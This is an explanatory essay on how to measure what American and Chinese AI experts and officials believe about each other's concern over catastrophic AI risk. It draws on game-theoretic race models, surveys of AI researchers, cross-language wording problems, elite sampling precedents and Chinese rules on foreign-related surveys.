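# Measuring what AI experts and officials believe about foreign counterparts' views of AI risk

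## What a second-order belief about AI risk is, and why it matters

Some AI researchers, company heads and government officials think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Others think this is very unlikely. The disagreement matters for diplomacy because the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are rivals, and a government that considers slowing its own development has to guess whether the other would slow down too. That guess depends partly on how seriously it believes people on the other side take the risk. This is a second-order belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes.

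Suppose two officials, one in Washington and one in Beijing, advise their governments on AI. The American thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. This is a first-order belief because it is about the risk itself. She also thinks her Chinese counterpart would say 2 percent, which is a second-order belief because it is about what he believes. He would actually say 10 percent too, and he thinks she would say 3 percent. They agree about the risk, but each thinks the other's estimate is much lower than it is.

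Four quantities describe such a pair: American concern, Chinese concern, the American estimate of Chinese concern, and the Chinese estimate of American concern. The actual difference is the difference between the first two, here zero. The perception gap is one side's estimate of the other's concern minus the other side's actual concern. The American official's gap is 2 minus 10, or −8 percentage points, and the Chinese official's is −7. A negative gap means that the official underestimates the counterpart's concern. The two sides' gaps can differ in size and in sign.

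Surveys that ask people in both countries the same questions about AI risk can measure the actual difference but not either gap, because respondents don't have to guess how people in the other country would answer. No published survey appears to have asked AI experts or officials for that guess. Some invented scores, on a scale from 0 (no concern) to 100 (the greatest concern), show that the actual difference is a poor guide to the gaps.

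| Situation | US concern | Chinese concern | US estimate of Chinese concern | Chinese estimate of US concern | Size of actual difference | Perception gaps (US, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and know it | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| They agree and do not know it | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −40, −40 |
| They disagree and know it exactly | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 0, 0 |
| They disagree and think they agree | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 | +40, −40 |

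If both sides are worried about AI but don't know that they agree, they need information about each other rather than further argument about the dangers. If they disagree and know it, that information would change nothing, and they would move closer only if at least one side changed its mind about the risk itself. The last row shows the result when each side assumes that the other shares its view.

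### A game in which the estimate decides

A simple game shows how a second-order belief can change a decision. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same ones.

| Own choice | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

In this example, each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other slows at 3, mutual racing at 2, and slowing alone at 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to slow should slow too (3.2 for slowing against 2.8 for racing). At 50 percent it should race (2 against 2.5),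 even though its goals and its own view of the danger haven't changed.

So two governments that would both slow if they expected the same of each other can end up racing, with 2 points each instead of 4, because each underestimates the chance that the other will slow. Some errors don't change the decision: a government that puts that chance at 20 percent when it is really 50 percent races either way. Wrongly expecting a rival to race also does less harm than wrongly expecting it to slow. Racing against a rival that was certain to slow loses one point (3 instead of 4), while slowing against a rival that was certain to race loses two (0 instead of 2). A cautious government may therefore prefer to err on the side of suspicion.

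The order of preferences is that of the Stag Hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to disarmament in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and concluded that "unless each person thinks that the others will cooperate, he himself will not." A hunter who voices doubts about the others can also give them a reason to expect him to leave, and so to leave first.

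The real contest may not have these payoffs. If racing alone paid 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and estimates of its intentions wouldn't matter. That game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the starting point for Root's model of the US-China race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Played once, his game ends in mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth. By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other does.

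*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, connects the dispute to beliefs about risk. It assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first either controls it and takes something from the loser, or loses control and ruins both. If neither side builds it, neither gains or loses anything. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. A side that puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent would gain 0.5 on average by racing while the other pauses (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9), so it races. At 20 percent, racing would lose 1.0 on average, so the side would rather pause if the other does. The preference switches at 10 percent, or in general at *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a catastrophe.

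On these payoffs, which game a Chinese official is playing depends on how large he believes the risk is, so an American who wants to predict him needs to know whether his estimate is above or below the level at which the game changes. The higher her own estimate of the risk, the less confident she needs to be that he will pause. If she puts the risk at 20 percent, the payoffs favor pausing once she thinks the other side is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If she puts it at 50 percent, that threshold falls to about 11 percent.

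*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues against all of this. It reasons that because a catastrophe would strike every player, it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when to deploy, so even an enormous danger deters nobody. The forum post's payoffs show when this cancellation holds. If a rival is going to race anyway, joining in doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, so the risk drops out of the comparison. But if the rival would pause, pausing too removes the risk altogether. The strength of the objection therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do, which is what is in question.

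### Concern is only one input

In the game, *p* is the probability that a rival will act a certain way, which depends only partly on how much the rival worries about catastrophe. A government may race even though it is worried, or slow down for lack of money or chips rather than out of worry.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes several of the other inputs in a model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. The model varies the harm from losing control, the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether the technology is feasible. When the states are nearly level and the winner takes everything, both may race even though both acknowledge that a race will probably end in ruin. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other sees a chance to overtake. The second-order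 belief has the most influence in the region of the model called Trust, where both states prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will exploit it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar division by modeling two profit-seeking firms, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own behavior alone. If the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so firms with identical incentives could settle into either, depending on what each expects. Secrecy would make pacing harder to sustain even if each firm accurately estimated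 its rival's concern, because a firm that can hide its progress for a time builds a larger lead before its rival can respond.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and other heads of American AI firms soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. An obvious obstacle to slowing down is the belief that a rival will press ahead.

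Jervis also points out that leaders cannot bind their successors and that a state that sincerely prefers restraint today may change its mind. A survey of present opinion cannot remove this doubt. He thinks the problem depends most on how much a state loses if it is exploited. In the worked game, raising the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1 means that the likelihood of the rival also slowing needs to be only one-half, rather than two-thirds. A country that could easily catch up after being cheated therefore needs less confidence that its rival will slow down.

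Formal models of AI races mostly leave out errors about the other side's beliefs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give both countries the same information and the same perceptions of the risks. The players in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) may disagree about how expensive safety is, but they know each other's beliefs exactly. Both assumptions keep the mathematics manageable but set the perception gap to zero, so neither model can be used to study the effects of misjudging the other side's beliefs. Abraham and colleagues nonetheless conclude that incentives will favor acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge requires each side to know the risks, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on, so an accurate second-order belief is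 the first requirement beyond each side's own view of the risks.

### Why the estimate may be wrong

Jervis had argued earlier, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), that errors of this kind are to be expected. A state must predict how others will act, he wrote, so it forms an image of their intentions, which may be false, and acts on it. New information does little to correct the image, because decision-makers tend to fit what they learn into what they already believe, and evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous enough to allow this. His hypotheses include an overall tendency to see other states as more hostile than they are, and a tendency to assume that everyone can see the intentions one isn't hiding.

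An American misjudgment of China illustrates the second tendency. During the Korean War, as American troops moved toward the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of the Chinese intervening to defend themselves, because they understood that America was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, cites the episode as one of many in which statesmen failed to see how their own actions looked to the other side. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis argues that statesmen assume their counterparts see the world as they do, put too little effort into finding out, and are more confident in the answer than the evidence allows. He remarks that one would expect every government to have an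 office for reconstructing the other side's view of the world.

Jervis acknowledges that underestimating hostility has also led to wars. He adds that a state might not serve its own values by correcting its suspicions, because trusting an enemy can do more harm than a needless arms race. He also notes that misperception played little part in some conflicts. The growing hostility between the United States and Japan in the 1930s, for example, largely reflected aims that really were incompatible. His cases are historical, and most concern hostile intent, which is different from how much a rival fears a danger common to both sides. The tendency to exaggerate hostility therefore does not show that governments underestimate each other's fear of AI.

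Survey evidence on AI shows at least that people's policy preferences vary with their beliefs about a rival. In a 2025 Gallup survey, reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39 percent of Americans supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. In a scenario where other nations had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that the survey covered 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. The Axios headline names China, but the scenario Vigers and Lall describe refers to other nations in general.

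A shift of 14 points is large for a change in one supposition, and it is in the direction the worked game would predict, with people readier to race when they imagine the other side racing. But the supposition was about a rival's weapons, not its view of AI risk. A respondent could imagine a foreign government that builds autonomous weapons despite fearing where AI will lead, or one that builds them without considering the risk, and the question did not distinguish between the two. The respondents were also members of the public, who neither set AI policy nor deal with foreign counterparts.

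## Choosing whose view is estimated and what counts as taking the risk seriously

Gallup's respondents had to decide for themselves which "other nations" to picture. A study of second-order beliefs has to specify whose view respondents are estimating, because its researchers must compare each estimate with what those people really think. If two Americans are asked how likely "China" thinks an AI catastrophe is, one might answer 2 percent with Xi Jinping in mind while the other answers 20 percent, thinking of a computer scientist she met at a conference, and they could both be right.

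Chinese experts disagree with each other about AI risk, as American ones do. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) describes one such disagreement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Wen Gao, who directs a large AI laboratory, called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility, while the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the head of the Shanghai AI Lab, Bowen Zhou, argued that research urgently needed to shift toward safety. Yet in 2021 Gao had co-written a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. An American who guessed that Gao worries about AI could therefore be right about how severe he thinks the harm could be but wrong about how soon he expects it.

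Government bodies differ too. In 2021 an expert committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to always remain under human control. The first AI rules from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main internet regulator, dealt with online content instead. Sheehan adds that several parts of the Chinese state are competing to lead on AI governance, so even asking about "Chinese regulators" leaves unclear whose view is being estimated.

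| Counterparts | What they can affect | Main difficulty in measuring their views |
|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | Whether the country slows down at all | They are few and rarely answer surveys |
| Regulators | Which tests and limits companies face | Agencies have different duties, and staff may repeat the official line |
| Security officials | How the state responds to a rival's AI | Secrecy |
| Company researchers | How firms build and test their systems | Employers may restrict what they say |
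| Academic advisers | What advice reaches the government | They are easier to reach, but their influence varies by country |

Ideally, a study would estimate the views of the leaders who decide whether their country slows down or races, but theirs are the private views researchers are least likely to obtain. Academic advisers are a reasonable substitute in China, where, according to Sheehan, senior scientists have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. In the United States, technology executives often dominate the debate. A study that pairs American professors with Chinese professors can therefore show whether scientists understand each other, but the two groups don't have the same influence. A study of whether the people who shape policy understand each other might have to pair American executives with Chinese academics.

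The choice of respondents can greatly change the result. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues report an October 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the question, the median was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and answer format and more than two years of AI progress.

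A usable target group is defined so that an outsider could list its members, for example as "people who work at an institution in mainland China and published at one of six named AI conferences last year" rather than "Chinese AI experts." The basis for calling someone Chinese also matters. Grace and colleagues found a median of 10 percent among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent among those who took it in North America or Europe. But the Asian group includes Indians, as well as Chinese graduates who now work in California, so the result is not an estimate of opinion in China.

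The question must also specify whether respondents should estimate the group's median or its mean. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers. A guess of 16 percent would be almost exactly right for the mean but 11 points too high for the median.

### Five meanings of "seriously"

"Taking the risk seriously" covers at least five things, and a person can do one without the others. The items below are for the counterparts themselves. To measure second-order beliefs, researchers would give the same items to people in the other country and ask how the median member of the named group would answer or, for the yes-or-no item, what percentage would answer yes.

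| Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Stated probability | "What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI systems acting outside human control will kill at least 1 million people before 2050?" |
| Rank among priorities | "Rank these by how urgently your government should act on them: job losses, fraud, false information, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, falling behind other countries in AI." |
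| Money and staff | "Of every 100 people in your organization who work on AI, how many work mainly on preventing a catastrophe?" |
| Willingness to slow down | "Suppose the other country stopped training more powerful AI systems for one year and inspectors could confirm it. Would you advise your government to do the same?" |
| Sincerity | "When you last spoke publicly about the danger of an AI catastrophe, did you make it sound greater than you privately believe it is, smaller, or about the same?" |

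Two probability estimates can be compared directly only if they refer to the same event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people or cost more than $100 billion. On average, its 272 experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause such a harm within five years. The 2023 survey, which set no time limit, found a lower average of 16.2 percent for extinction or disempowerment. These results don't contradict each other, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than either of those outcomes.

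American security experts set another threshold in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). They call a risk catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population (roughly 68 million people in the United States or 280 million in China), or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. They define an existential risk by the same percentages worldwide, so an event could count as existential even if it left most of humanity unharmed. The sample item avoids all these labels and gives a number of deaths and a date.

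A rank shows how much priority someone gives the risk relative to other problems. An official may think a catastrophe is fairly likely and still rank unemployment first, because people are losing jobs now and he is held responsible for it. Ratings of "concern" are harder to interpret. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of 11 AI scenarios deserved, they could not tell whether respondents gave a scenario a high rating because they thought it would be disastrous or because they thought it was likely.

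Researchers can check answers about money and staff against budgets, which makes exaggeration riskier. In an October 2023 paper, Yao, the Chinese policy adviser Lan Xue and others asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A company could spend far less than that because its managers are unworried or because it is short of money, so low spending alone doesn't show a lack of concern.

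Willingness to slow down is closest to what the other government needs to predict, but the survey question has to state what the rival is doing. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change would affect all projects equally. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Yet 70 percent of those who answered another question wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Whether most researchers count as taking the risk seriously therefore depends on which question is used.

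Sincerity is the hardest to measure, because anyone who exaggerates in public has a reason to deny it in a survey. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI, at a British summit in November 2023. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making, so the signature might have reflected real concern or diplomatic calculation. An American who knows all of China's statements on AI may still estimate that Chinese concern is low because she doesn't believe them. Confidential answers from Chinese respondents are a better check on her estimate than more official documents, which contain only what a government chose to publish.

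### Why 3 percent and 5 percent can both be right

Two large surveys of AI researchers show how much the form of a question can change the apparent level of concern. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

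That figure may miss some people worried about catastrophe, because the coders put worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act as people intend and stay under their control, in a separate category with 4.0 percent. Each answer could belong to up to three categories, so between 4.0 and 7.4 percent of answers fell into at least one of the two. Karanam, the main coder, likewise writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure gives an incomplete picture. Some answers under malicious use may also have been about mass killing, since many of the researchers who mentioned misuse gave no details.

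In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of those they reached. They asked random subsets of respondents one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
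| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Its median and mean estimates were nevertheless higher, perhaps because the question made respondents think of a particular route to disaster. Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect from a related study of college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when researchers gave them examples of the odds of other rare events.

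The two surveys can both be accurate because a person's main worry need not be the worst outcome she considers possible. A researcher who is nearly certain that AI will spread false information, and who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, may well write "misinformation" when a survey asks for one worry and "5 percent" when it asks for a probability. The 2023 responses are consistent with this. In that survey, 86 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. An official in Beijing could therefore cite one large survey to support the belief that 3 percent of foreign AI researchers worry about extinction, and a colleague could cite the other to support the belief that 40 percent do.

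O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and leaves little room for other ideas of what is risky. They also point out that an organization focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests the survey may have been biased toward alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views, and the team found no sign of a large bias in who responded.

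The objection is strong when the 5 percent figure is treated as a forecast. It is weaker when the figure is used to measure what researchers believe, because a poor forecast can still be a sincere belief. An open question is a good benchmark for an estimate of what comes first to researchers' minds, but a poor one for an estimate of probability, because it cannot show how likely extinction seems to someone who answers "jobs."

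Neither survey is an adequate benchmark for Chinese opinion today, because both describe views from 2023 or 2024. The London survey was also in English only, and about 300 (8 percent) of the 3,765 people who named their country of work were in China.

Grace and colleagues came close to a second-order question when they asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when AI would outperform people at every task. Forty-four percent answered "not much," 46 percent "a moderate amount" and 10 percent "a lot." But "typical" is vague, and respondents gave no figure for the typical researcher's view, so nobody can check how accurate they were.

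### Asking the same question in two languages

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. As Sheehan explains, it may refer to catastrophic risks, to the cybersecurity of AI models or to keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. For years senior Chinese leaders called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and the context suggests they mainly meant national security and the state's control over the technology. A Chinese official could truthfully say in a survey that he worries greatly about AI *anquan* while thinking of censorship. If the researchers translated the word as "safety," they would record him as worried about catastrophe, and an American who had correctly guessed that he wasn't would appear to be wrong.

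Context sometimes makes an ambiguous term clear. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of oversight of AI *anquan*. Sheehan infers that the term meant large-scale threats to public safety, because the passage also deals with disasters, food, drugs and biological hazards, while another section covers AI-generated content. A survey item has no surrounding document, so it should describe the event itself.

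Back-translation is a common check. One translator puts the English item into Chinese, and another, who hasn't seen the original, puts the Chinese back into English. The researchers compare the two English versions and revise the Chinese where they differ. This catches mistakes and awkward phrases, but it can miss ambiguity. For example, "AI safety" may be translated as *anquan* and then back into "AI safety," although many Chinese readers would have understood something else. Researchers can reveal the problem by interviewing a few people from each country and having them explain the item in their own words.

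Bilingual glossaries help with technical terms. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI since 2019. At a meeting in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms and each gave its own definitions of nine. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds of talks and three terminology reports from each side. The teams wrote parallel glossaries, although China Daily calls the result a shared one. Parallel glossaries are more useful for designing a survey. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told the newspaper that comparing definitions helped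 the two sides "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge."

For example, the American experts define "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The broader Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to operate according to the objectives humans intended, which could include an ordinary malfunction. Drawing on China's official risk framework, it also includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This would cover terrorists using AI to learn how to make such weapons, which many Americans would call misuse.

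Such a difference can produce an apparent perception gap where none exists. Suppose people in both countries see a 5 percent chance that an AI system escapes human control and a separate 6 percent chance that terrorists use AI to build such a weapon. An American estimates that her Chinese counterpart would put "loss of control" at 5 percent. He counts both dangers under that term and answers 11 percent. The calculated gap is −6 points even though she understands his views correctly. Researchers can use the glossaries to spot such differences, but neither glossary binds a government, and a regulator who has never read them may use the words differently.

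Even a perfect translation leaves the problem that people use rating scales differently. An official in one country may call herself "very worried" at a level of concern that an official in the other would call "somewhat worried." Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. One might read:

> Director L. runs a government office with 40 staff who work on AI. She thinks it unlikely, but possible, that AI systems will escape human control and kill millions of people. Two of her staff work on preventing this. She raises the subject with her minister about once a year. How worried is Director L. about an AI catastrophe? (1 = not at all worried, 5 = extremely worried)

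Suppose a Chinese official rates his own concern 4 and that of Director L., a vignette character, 5, while an American official rates her own concern 3 and Director L.'s 2. The Chinese official's raw rating is higher, but he places himself below Director L. while the American places herself above, so using Director L. as the reference point reverses their order. Two or three vignettes with different levels of concern would place each official more precisely.

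The correction assumes that respondents judge Director L. by the standard they apply to themselves, and that readers in both countries picture much the same person. The second assumption could fail here, since raising a danger with a minister once a year may be routine in one government and bold in another. Where it holds, the vignette can also serve as a reference point for second-order estimates. An American can estimate what share of Chinese regulators are more worried than Director L., rather than guess a number on their scale, and researchers can compare that estimate with the share who rate themselves as more worried than Director L.

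## Reaching experts and officials in both countries

A question about Director L. is only useful if comparable people in both countries answer it. To find them, researchers list everyone in the target group in each country, pair roles that involve the same work, and draw names and send invitations in the same way in both countries. They also record what happened to each invitation. If 40 of 400 regulators respond, researchers need to know whether the other 360 refused, never saw the email or had changed jobs, because people who refuse to discuss AI risk may think differently about it from people who never saw the invitation.

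### Finding names

| Source of names | Whom it finds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists from conferences and journals | Researchers who publish | Most officials, and researchers whose employers keep their work secret |
| Official directories | People in listed posts | People in secret posts, recent appointees and informal advisers |
| Professional networks | People the organizer knows | People outside the organizer's circle, including its critics |
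| Referral by earlier respondents | Members of small, closed groups | People with few contacts in the group |

Author lists are the easiest to match across countries because the same rule can be used in both, such as publication at any of six AI conferences. But few officials write conference papers, and the rule would also miss a Chinese professor who advises a ministry and publishes only in Chinese policy journals.

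Directories work better for officials, if someone publishes who holds which post. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public, Experts Differ on China Policies* (2012) describes a survey of American foreign affairs experts that took most of its names from the online directory Leadership Library. Pew set a minimum rank, which for civilians was the equivalent of a deputy office director. It then added scholars who had written about US-China security and retired officers whom news articles had quoted on subjects such as East Asia. Those additions favor people who speak in public, whose views may not be typical of their quieter colleagues.

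Referral (snowball) sampling starts with a few respondents and asks each to suggest others. It can reach groups for which no list exists, such as security officials who work on AI, but people tend to suggest those they know and agree with. The Americans a Chinese expert can most easily recommend are those who attend unofficial dialogues, and they have had more chances than most to learn what Chinese experts think. A study of second-order beliefs that relies on them will probably understate the perception gap.

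### The 2012 surveys of American and Chinese elites

Pew's survey was the American half of the US-China Security Perceptions Project, which is a useful precedent because it polled the public and elites in both countries in the same year. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, coordinated the project with the China Strategic Culture Promotion Association, a civil society group in Beijing. Peking University's Research Center for Contemporary China surveyed 2,597 urban Chinese adults, and Pew surveyed 1,004 American adults. *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey* (Swaine, Odell and colleagues, 2013) describes the make-up of the elite samples of 305 Americans and 358 Chinese.

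| Group | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 54 serving national officials | 75 officials, mostly retired and mainly from provinces and cities |
| Military | 52 retired officers | 73 scholars at military research institutions |
| Business | 74 business and trade leaders | 70 business and trade leaders |
| Scholars | 93 academics, think tank experts and heads of nongovernmental organizations | 76 scholars at nonmilitary institutions |
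| Media | 32 journalists and commentators | 64 media professionals |

Giving each group the same weight in both countries easily corrects for differences in group size, but the mismatch in roles is harder to correct. For instance, 27 percent of the Chinese government group called the United States an enemy, while only 2 percent of the American government group said that of China. The two governments may really have differed that much, but the American group was then working in national government, while the Chinese group was mostly retired local officials. Part of the difference could therefore be between serving and retired officials, or between national and local ones. Weighting cannot separate these explanations because the Chinese sample contained few serving national officials. Swaine and colleagues warn that the two countries' government groups are not directly comparable, and neither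 are their military groups.

Matching people by what they do works better than matching them by title. Researchers could define a role as "drafts the safety rules that AI companies must follow" and list the posts in each country that fit it, at similar ranks. Some roles will have no counterpart. No American agency does quite what China's Cyberspace Administration does, and the Communist Party has policy staff outside the government ministries. Answers from people in such posts are still worth collecting, but researchers should report them separately, because including them in only one country's average would mean the two averages no longer cover comparable groups.

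The two teams also recruited very differently. Pew mailed 1,819 people letters signed by the heads of the three American sponsors, then followed up by email and telephone. It reports an overall response rate of 20 percent, ranging from 40 percent among scholars to 11 percent among government officials. None of the 91 members of Congress it contacted completed the survey.

In China, the association drew up the elite list from its own contacts, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Xi'an, and set a quota for each of the five groups. It approached 423 people and obtained 358 usable questionnaires, a completion rate of 85 percent, according to the *Report on 2012 China-U.S. Security Perceptions Project* (2012), by the association and the Peking University center. Only 15 people refused. Another 18 never returned an electronic form, staff could not reach 11, and 21 forms were incomplete or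 had identical answers throughout.

The 85 percent rate is the share of the association's own contacts who agreed to help it, so it doesn't show that the Chinese sample was more representative than the one with a 20 percent rate. The 358 respondents were only 51 percent of the 700 people originally on the list, and the report does not explain how 700 became 423. Participants also filled in most of the usable questionnaires at conferences and training sessions, while the association's staff supervised. This made it awkward to refuse, and perhaps also to give an answer the association might dislike.

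Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, had similar trouble finding counterparts for a second parallel survey from the same period. Its *Opinion Survey 2012* (2012) covered the public, opinion leaders and business leaders in both countries, but sampled the policy community only in the United States. The Chinese business sample was 162 executives in three cities. The reported margins of error for the American elite groups range from 6.2 to 16.2 percentage points. A random sample of about 37 people would have a margin of 16.2 points, so only a very large difference between countries would stand out.

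The 2012 project included a question close to a second-order one, which asked Chinese elites whether they thought the United States would intervene militarily if China used force against Taiwan. More than 60 percent thought it would if Taiwan had not declared independence. If Taiwan had, 46 percent thought the United States would intervene and 37 percent thought it would not.

Pew asked American experts whether their country *should* use force in the same two cases. Most in every group favored force if there had been no declaration. If there had been one, at least six in ten officials, scholars, business leaders and journalists opposed it, as did half the retired officers. Chinese elites were thus somewhat more likely to expect intervention after a declaration than American experts were to favor it.

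The Chinese respondents predicted an action and the Americans gave an opinion, so the difference between their answers is not a perception gap. An American official can believe that her government should stay out of a war but would join it. Measuring the gap would have required asking the Chinese respondents what percentage of American officials favored intervention. The Chinese results also depended heavily on who was surveyed. In the case of a declaration, 61 percent of Chinese media professionals expected intervention, compared with 26 percent of nonmilitary scholars.

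### Chinese rules on foreign surveys

Foreign researchers may not survey people in China on their own. China's National Bureau of Statistics set out the main rules in its *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004). A survey is "foreign-related" if a person or organization abroad commissions it, pays for it, cooperates in it or receives its results. The rules would therefore cover a joint study with an American university even if a Chinese university did all the fieldwork with its own money. They apply to interviews and observation as well as questionnaires.

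A foreign organization must work through a Chinese institution licensed for such surveys, and the statistics authorities must approve each project in advance unless it is market research. Foreign organizations' offices in China may do only market research, so they can't run other surveys themselves. The State Council of China's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017) repeat both requirements. They also allow fines of up to 2 million yuan for an illegal survey that earned little or nothing, compared with 500 to 1,000 yuan for noncommercial ones under the 2004 rules. The 2004 rules are still in use, and the Chongqing Municipal Bureau of Statistics cites them as a legal basis for its permit procedures in *重庆市统计行政许可、行政检查裁量权实施规范* (2025).

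The Chinese institution's application includes the contract, a plan describing the respondents and method, and the full questionnaire or interview outline. The authorities have 20 working days to decide and can take 10 more. Any later change to the project needs a new approval, which makes it hard to improve a survey along the way. If trial interviews, which themselves need approval, show that respondents read *anquan* as censorship, the researchers have to apply again before they can use the corrected wording. An interviewer following up an unexpected answer has to stay within the approved outline. The practical solution is to test the wording first on Chinese speakers outside mainland China, although they may not read it as an official in Beijing would.

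The rules forbid any survey that might reveal state secrets, endanger national security or disturb social order, among other things. When the government issued them, officials said they were meant to protect state secrets and social stability, according to CECC's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a note by a US congressional commission on China. The rules don't say which facts about AI would count as secret, so the Chinese partner has to judge. Asking how many staff at a military laboratory work on AI safety seems risky, as does asking what advice an official has given on slowing AI development. An official's personal estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is less likely to be a secret, though he may still prefer not to give one. American officials cannot disclose classified information either, and their agencies may restrict what they tell outsiders.

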